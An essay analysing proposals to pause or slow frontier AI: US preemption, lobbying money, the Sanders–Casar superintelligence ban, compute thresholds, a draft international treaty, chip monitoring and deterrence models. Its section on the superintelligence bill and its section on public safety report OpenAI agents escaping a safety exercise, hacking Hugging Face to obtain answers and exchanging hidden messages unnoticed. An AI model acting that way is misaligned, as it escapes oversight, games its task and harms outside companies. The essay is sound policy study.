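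The draft's preemption is itself a moratorium on regulation. It would last three years, the same term Congress first gave the moratorium on internet taxes, which Congress kept renewing and eventually made permanent. AI developers would have at least as strong a reason to seek renewal as internet providers did.

Not all developers want preemption, though. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei proposed federal legislation that should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz), with states free to go further in most areas. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he would let Congress preempt states on matters such as deepfakes and content labels, but not on the most capable models. Congress has so far passed no general preemption of state AI laws, and SB 53 remains in force.

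### Lobbying and election money

Federal disclosures show how quickly the AI developers have built up their lobbying.

| Federal lobbying | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.76 million | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $280,000 | $720,000 | About $3.1 million |
| Meta | $19.3 million | $24.4 million | $26.3 million |

Meta's total covers all its lobbying, including on children's safety and privacy, so it doesn't show how much the company spent lobbying on AI. The disclosures also leave out lobbying of state governments, which decided SB 1047 and the RAISE Act.

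The election money is much larger. Leading the Future, a political group that favors a single set of light national rules, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta reportedly set aside $65 million for state races. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI regulation. That group hoped to raise at least $50 million in all.

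On those early-2026 figures, the groups wary of regulation had $190 million, nearly four times what Public First Action hoped for. This roughly fits Olson's argument about concentrated interests, though the vendors who helped lift Virginia's facial recognition ban had far less money. But the AI industry is split, as some industries were over ozone-depleting chemicals, and its members change their minds. In November 2026 Brockman put his name to OpenAI's proposal for common limits on superintelligence.

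Almost none of this money is spent arguing for a halt. Anthropic funds candidates who want regulation, but its chief executive opposes a full stop. Supporters of a legal pause therefore can't count on support from even the friendliest part of the industry.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced this bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the announcement referred to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped a safety exercise and hacked the company to find the answers to their assignment. The bill's timing fits Birkland's account of focusing events.

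*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, combines a moratorium with a permanent ban on superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

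According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the moratorium would stop work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. It would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

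The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of California's. A data center with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach it in about 29 days. Reaching California's 10²⁶ would take more than nine months. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the pause would cover successors to models that are already several years old.

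A third provision, broader than the other two, lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives three: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. A fourth is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

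In their press release, the sponsors described today's models as able to hack into computers and automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) concludes that, on this description, the bill would outlaw systems that companies already use. That is a fair reading of the text, and it is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI. A ban on possession would also apply to models that companies keep for internal use, which most proposals do not cover. But it would give nearly every developer, and many of their customers, a reason to fight the bill.

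Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, including for reckless violations, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The new department would be the main enforcer, but the pause would start before the department existed, so federal prosecutors would presumably enforce it at first.

Inaction would prolong the pause, as with the rule for city bureaus in Portland, Oregon. To end the pause, a president who disliked it would have to staff the new department quickly and write weak rules, while one who liked it could prolong it by leaving posts empty. The rules would probably take a long time in any case, as did those that replaced the 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding.

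Some people who worry about AI oppose the bill too. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects a permanent ban by one country in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), though he wants an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but asked for something "more measured". Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed the bill.

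Sanders had already tried to restrict an input to AI in March 2026, when he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. The halt would be easy to police because data centers are hard to hide, but companies could keep training models in existing ones.

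### A speed limit on AI research

Amodei's alternative is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human guidance. His outline for legislation has five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development in general. The speed limit would extend Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait to 60 to 90 days and make it mandatory for every frontier developer.

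In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for more than he had before. He compared AI models to aircraft and proposed that independent testers examine the most powerful ones for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a release. In effect, he was asking Congress for the power that California and New York had removed from their bills. He wrote that Anthropic had supported disclosure laws such as SB 53 because it was too early to know what stricter rules should say, and that this was no longer true.

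A waiting period is easier to check than the superintelligence bill's list of traits. An inspector needs to know when a company finished training a model and when its researchers started using it, and both dates should appear in the company's records. Deciding whether a system "greatly" accelerates research is much harder. Reason cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI used in research. A court would have to decide whether doubling counts as "greatly." A company could still evade a waiting period by releasing many small updates and arguing that none of them was a new frontier model.

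| Measure | End date | Main exceptions | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | None | Lighter duties for developers with revenue up to $500 million | California's attorney general |
| RAISE Act | None; starts January 2027 | Smaller developers; universities | New York's attorney general and a new state office |
| EU high-risk duties | None; start December 2027 and August 2028 | Military uses; research | Mainly national regulators |
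| Draft preemption of state laws | After three years | State laws on matters other than AI development | Courts |
| Ban on superintelligence | None | None in the sponsors' summary | New federal department |
| Pause on advanced AI | When the department is staffed and has rules | Systems below 10²⁵ operations | New federal department |
| Amodei's speed limit | 60 to 90 days for each model | Research using earlier models | Federal government |

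### Public safety on both sides

In the fights over facial recognition, police and vendors had the argument from public safety mostly to themselves. Over AI, each side uses it.

The case for a halt rests on recent incidents. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says that the escaped OpenAI agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged that their models hacked other companies. The press release adds that AI has been used to create new viruses, which could help someone make a biological weapon.

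The incidents show that developers can't reliably contain their current models and may not notice a failure for days. They don't show that a model has caused a catastrophe or that the next round of training would lead to one. The sponsors also quote promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to stop if safeguards fell behind, and accuse the companies of doing nothing meaningful to honor them. The accusation was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some of its training two weeks earlier. The Anthropic promise they quote, made in 2023, was also out of date, because the company had withdrawn it in February.

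Amodei argues against a halt on the grounds that well-built AI is one of the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. For example, his company's Claude Mythos Preview showed that a frontier model can endanger banks and critical infrastructure, but the same ability to find security weaknesses helps defenders fix them. If attackers will get such models anyway, defenders need them first. This is a good reason to use current models for defense but a weaker reason to train the next one, which would also give attackers new capabilities once it leaked or a rival matched it.

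The effect on medicine also depends on whether a law pauses training or bans possession of certain models. Amodei expects AI to produce many more drug candidates, and treatments for diseases that have none, so a delay could lead to deaths. He also writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he fears that the number of new candidates will overwhelm it. A one-year pause in training would let researchers keep working with existing models while regulators reviewed those candidates, so it would probably delay treatments by less than a year. A ban on possessing models with precursor traits could do far more harm, because it might take away tools that researchers already use. Casar says he is excited about medical breakthroughs, but the text of his bill puts some of them at risk.

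Trump, the most powerful opponent of a pause, opposes it because of competition with China. He told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead. Amodei also says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he thinks the American lead is large enough that the country could give up some of it for safety, provided that export controls keep advanced chips from China. Casar rejects the demand that a domestic pause wait for an international agreement, although his bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement.

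### What voters say they want

Polls find wide support for caution on AI, though the size of the majority depends on the options offered. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether they would prioritize keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or developing AI as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. But people can want safety rules, or just better protection of personal data, without wanting anyone to stop training models.

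In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, asked 2,000 American adults a question closer to the superintelligence bill. Of those surveyed, 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favored fast development without regulation. The 64% includes both people who want a conditional halt and people who want a permanent ban, and Marcus's objection to the bill shows how much that difference can matter.

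Neither question mentioned China or slower medical progress, which opponents of a pause would raise in a real campaign. On the other hand, both polls predate the incidents of 2026. Respondents also give up nothing by supporting a pause in a poll, and a majority that ranks AI below prices or health care may not change any votes in Congress.

The bill has almost no chance of passing in the few weeks left of this Congress, which Republicans control. Fortune reports that lawmakers have struggled to agree even on much milder rules. But the issue does not divide neatly along party lines. Sanders attended an AI conference in September alongside Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. The balance of power in Washington will also shift soon, after the midterm elections.

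Casar is preparing for that with what he calls a "skinny bill", which would forbid only recursive self-improvement until people have better control of it. He thinks it might attract some Republicans. It would affect fewer companies than the full bill and targets the same danger as Amodei's speed limit, so at least one large developer might negotiate over it instead of opposing it. Trump could still veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber.

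## How long an international AI pause could hold

An American law like Casar's would not bind developers in China, and a joint pause would have to survive the two countries' distrust of each other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a fifteen-article treaty meant to withstand that distrust in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. They admit that no government is ready to sign such a treaty, but the draft shows how much a lasting pause would have to control.

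### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use.

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill and about a third of the computation the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Developers could train their existing models further, using at most 10²³ operations, and people could keep using those models.

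The limits would be enforced by monitoring chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have 120 days to move the chips to a declared and monitored data center. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be too slow for most forbidden runs. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onward, which looks feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors.

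Inspectors inside the data centers could measure power use or rerun declared jobs to see whether the results match. They could also slow the connections between chips, which would hinder training more than running a finished model because training requires chips to exchange far more data.

Chips already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Enforcing a 16-chip limit would therefore depend on sales records, informants and each government's willingness to search its own territory.

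The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but without these restrictions, better algorithms would undo the limits on compute.

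The draft agreement's weakest part is enforcement against its two main signatories, the United States and China. They would initially form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus and must approve any surprise inspection of a suspected site, so either country could apparently block an inspection on its own soil. Each could still monitor the other through satellites, spies and access to declared data centers. The draft permits military strikes on a forbidden project as a last resort, but that threat is much less credible against a nuclear power than against a small state.

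### How a fixed limit weakens

The draft has no end date, so it would not expire as California's moratorium on facial recognition did. But as algorithms improve, developers can build a more capable model with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, inspectors who started by monitoring clusters of 16 chips would have to monitor clusters of about five after one year, about two after two years, and single chips after three.

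The same arithmetic shows how long a secret project would need. Suppose it has a share *s* of the compute that a forbidden model requires. Each year, better algorithms divide the requirement by *a*, and the project's own compute grows by a factor of *g*. It has enough when *s* × (*a* × *g*)ᵗ = 1, which gives

*t* = ln(1/*s*) / ln(*a* × *g*)

The table gives the result in years for a project that starts with 1% of what it needs. The rates are assumptions, chosen to show how the controls interact.

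| | Algorithms cut the need 3-fold a year | Algorithms cut the need 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Project's compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Project's compute does not grow | 4.2 | 11.4 |

Controlling only chips or only research adds at most about two years. Controlling both adds nine years, because the project keeps gaining quickly as long as either its compute grows fast or its algorithms improve fast. Finding nine-tenths of the project's chips at the start would add 2.1 years if algorithms improved threefold a year and its compute did not grow.

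The true rates could be much worse. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates of algorithmic progress from threefold to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, the project would need only 1.1 years even without new chips. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold on its own. A jump that size would shorten the 4.2 years in the table by almost two years and the 11.4 years by nearly five.

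Negotiators could lower the limit as algorithms improve, but the draft makes this difficult. The head of its technical body could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, and either the United States or China could block approval. By default, the limit would therefore stay the same but restrain less each year, and supporters of the pause would need repeated agreement to preserve its original effect. Senators who wanted to keep California's moratorium had a similar problem, although they knew in advance when it would come.

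Letting people run existing models creates another difficulty. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that those models could do little to advance the creation of superintelligence. That judgment is out of date, since AI is already speeding up research at the leading developers. Even if a government banned human researchers from improving algorithms, models running on permitted chips could still improve them unless inspectors also checked what the models were doing.

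### The cost of deterring a secret project

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long two rivals would both prefer to keep an agreement to pause AI. Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. They agree to stop improving AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. Both keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months.

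The table gives the payoff to a country for each choice, before it pays for monitoring.

| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| It advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore advance and each gets a payoff of 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

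Monitoring makes cheating less attractive because a country that discovers it in time can restart its own program, which leaves both countries with a payoff of 1.0. If *p* is the chance of discovery in time, a country that cheats can expect 1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*). Once *p* reaches about 32%, this is no better than the 2.5 it would get by complying, so deterrence does not require near-certain detection.

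"In time" means before the follower catches up. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. This is because it initially gets 81% of its progress by absorbing the leader's advances, and a halted leader makes none. As the follower gains more chips, the time it would need falls to 8.6 months after a year of pausing and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors have less time to reach the same 32% chance, so they must look harder, which increases the burden on each country.

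In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 with the agreement and 1.0 without it, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. The required monitoring costs each country 0.86 at the start and reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. From then on, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring, even though the follower is exactly as far behind as when they signed.

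| Change to the example | Last month in which both would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Inspectors cannot keep the same standard for detection speed throughout a pause. A system that takes ten months to discover cheating is fast enough on the first day but too slow a year later. Negotiators could require faster detection as the pause continues or slow the growth of compute. In Gan's model, the time to respond would not shrink if compute stopped growing, and the Scher draft lets its council cap yearly chip production.

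Inspections strong enough to deter a rational government can still miss most cheating. In the example, a cheater has a 32% chance of being discovered, and so a 68% chance of success. By Gan's formula, cutting the chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, far more than either country would pay for. A government that considers a single undetected violation fatal would need stronger inspections than the deterrence calculation implies.

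Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The result also depends on counting a temporary lead as a win. In the simulation, the follower overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced stage first. If only reaching that stage first counted as winning, the follower's cheating would not change who won.

The danger of a race can also undermine the agreement. When Gan uses the simulation's figure of an 80% chance that a race ends in catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after catching the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart does not deter it. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, which makes the threat more credible. The agreement works only from about month 6 to month 10. Greater fear of AI would make governments more willing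 to sign, but it could also make violations harder for them to punish.

### Changes that governments could not undo

Governments could lose the ability to impose a pause before they try. Barnett, who helped write the draft treaty, lists 15 ways this might happen and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
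| Hardware | Owners defeat the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips; chip production spreads | |
| Training limits | | Developers train across many small sites; research restrictions fail | Algorithms improve; new methods need less compute |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone develops one; someone releases one; one spreads by itself |
| Politics | Companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts among states | |

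Most facial recognition moratoria that ended did so for political reasons, and Barnett considers such failures the easiest to reverse. Virginia's ban came back after four years. Reinstating a pause on AI might come too late, because during any gap a developer could finish a model that no later law could remove.

Nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy of such a model has been deleted. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, small enough for a portable drive, and developers routinely save many copies during training. A model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few, so inspectors who had been watching large data centers would also have to find small clusters.

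Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to build a catastrophic successor. Some models that already accelerate AI research may meet this broad definition. If they do, a treaty that regulated only training would come too late, and governments would also have to monitor how people use existing models.

Barnett knows of no reliable sign that would show governments when they are about to lose the option of a halt, and so advises them to act early. They could find out who owns AI chips, fit new ones with devices that report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying it. They could also require developers to report what their models can do. Uncertainty about a deadline would by itself justify acting at almost any moment, but these measures are also much less disruptive than a halt and would help a government that only wanted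 to enforce export controls. Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their own plan that a state that tracks chips and researchers could misuse that power.

### How a pause should end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines eight earlier arms control and environmental agreements and finds that none includes a condition that would end it completely, such as achieving its purpose. Most focus on how a dissatisfied country may leave. Drafters of an AI treaty would therefore have little precedent for deciding what counts as safe enough to resume development.

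Finke compares possible conditions for loosening a limit on compute. In the table, accuracy is how well a condition tracks the real danger, and sovereignty is how much freedom it leaves to governments.

| Condition | Accuracy | Ease of verifying | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A date arrives | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A government cites extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
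| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Countries create a joint AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's preparations are sufficient | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Making preparedness the condition for lifting a pause fits the purpose best, but such a condition is hard to write. Finke describes an AI system that people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from, without anyone making it fail all ten test cases. When its developers opened the test to the public, several people made it fail all ten within five days. If negotiators had made the earlier result their condition, they would have lifted the pause because of a safeguard that soon failed. Virginia's accuracy test for facial recognition had the same weakness, because software could pass it without being safe for the use the public cared about.

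Finke therefore recommends that countries impose the limit first and write the conditions later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new international organization would propose conditions covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. Any country could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, a period based on the shortest time anyone has taken to build a large AI data center so far.

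Starting with a temporary limit is sensible when nobody can yet define safety, and governments are more likely to sign a pause they can leave. But the pause appears to expire by default, so one major power could end it by rejecting every proposed condition. Companies that expected it to end could prepare to restart at full speed. The secret project described above would also reach its goal within the five years, taking 4.2 years at the threefold rate even with no new chips.

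The Scher draft has the opposite bias, because it lasts indefinitely and requires a year's notice to withdraw, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. This requirement would discourage withdrawal if countries obeyed it, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China surrendering its data centers to comply with a treaty it was leaving. It might also deter them from signing. Combining the two designs would keep the limit in force while governments argued about the conditions and still give them a realistic way out.

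### Whether progress would leap afterwards

Some people oppose a pause because they think it would make AI less safe by creating an overhang, a stock of unused computing power that would let AI advance suddenly once the pause ended. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year through a five-year pause, developers would restart with almost 100 times as much. Safety researchers would then have little time to study each new generation of models, and society little time to adjust.

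For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause that had an outside cause and was followed by unusually fast growth because an important input had improved in the meantime. It found no good example.

The land speed record came closest to returning to its earlier trend after a pause. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, but during the war engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds then rose rapidly for two years without quite reaching the earlier trend. Few people had the money or a strong reason to build such cars, which may explain why nobody used jet engines sooner. AI developers would have plenty of money and strong reasons to build new systems.

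AI Impacts suggests three reasons overhangs are rare. Governments usually keep some rules when they lift a ban, as they did with recombinant DNA. Investors and talented people move to other fields. And an input improves more slowly when its main customers stop buying it.

These reasons are weaker for an AI pause than they look. AI Impacts expects temporary bans to be renewed because the coalitions that passed them will still exist, but in California and Baltimore those coalitions were too weak to win renewal when the deadline came. Demand for chips might also continue if companies could keep selling access to existing models. The failure to find precedents is some evidence against a leap, but few technologies have an input that improves as fast as AI chips do.

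Negotiators can reduce the overhang by capping chip production during the pause and by raising the training limit in steps, as Finke proposes. Even a large overhang doesn't necessarily make a pause harmful. Gan's simulation includes one, since both countries restart with more compute, yet a 12-month joint pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%. The improvement comes from safety research during the pause. Gan assumes this research is as productive with old AI systems as with new ones, which people who worry about overhang doubt.

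### Pausing without China

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants American developers to slow down but warns that not building AI could place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In a sequel two months later, he rejected a full stop for the same reason, and also because of AI's benefits and his belief that developers can build it safely.

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States should pause AI research now, before China has agreed to anything. Lifland says a pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead, while trying to slow China down.

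Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so China has to take part. Lifland reads Amodei as believing a domestic slowdown could be enough, though Amodei does not say so directly.

Estimates of how long Chinese developers would take to catch up during an American pause differ by a factor of two. Scher and colleagues expect the nearest Chinese company to need about six months. Gan's model uses 12 months, partly because Chinese developers would have no new American advances to learn from. That figure is an input taken from the AI Futures Project, so it does not independently support the project's plan.

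In the simulation, a 12-month American pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 29%, close to the 27% for a joint pause of the same length. But the American pause uses up the entire US lead over China, while a joint pause could continue, lowering the chance to 2.3% after 36 months. All these figures assume that the first country to build the most advanced AI can then prevent a disaster caused by the other. Without that assumption, the chance is 94% with a 12-month American pause, compared with 99% in a race, because China's program goes ahead with weaker safety research.

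People who think a few careful months would be enough can therefore support a pause without China, but those who think safety will take a decade can't rely on one. For them, the AI Futures Project's plan makes sense only as a first step toward a pause that includes China. The Soviet Union set a loose precedent in 1958, when it announced a halt to nuclear tests almost five months before the United States offered one. China might instead use the time to catch up, and an American threat to resume development would persuade it to pause only if Chinese leaders believed the threat.

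In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But Bauschard objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without explaining which capabilities would matter, or how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination. The objection is reasonable, because how much of its lead the United States can give up for safety depends on what a lead of, say, two months is worth.

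An agreement between only the United States and China would not be enough for a long pause either. Scher and colleagues expect the next closest country to catch up within a couple of years, so the United States and China would have to bring other countries into the agreement or keep advanced chips away from them.
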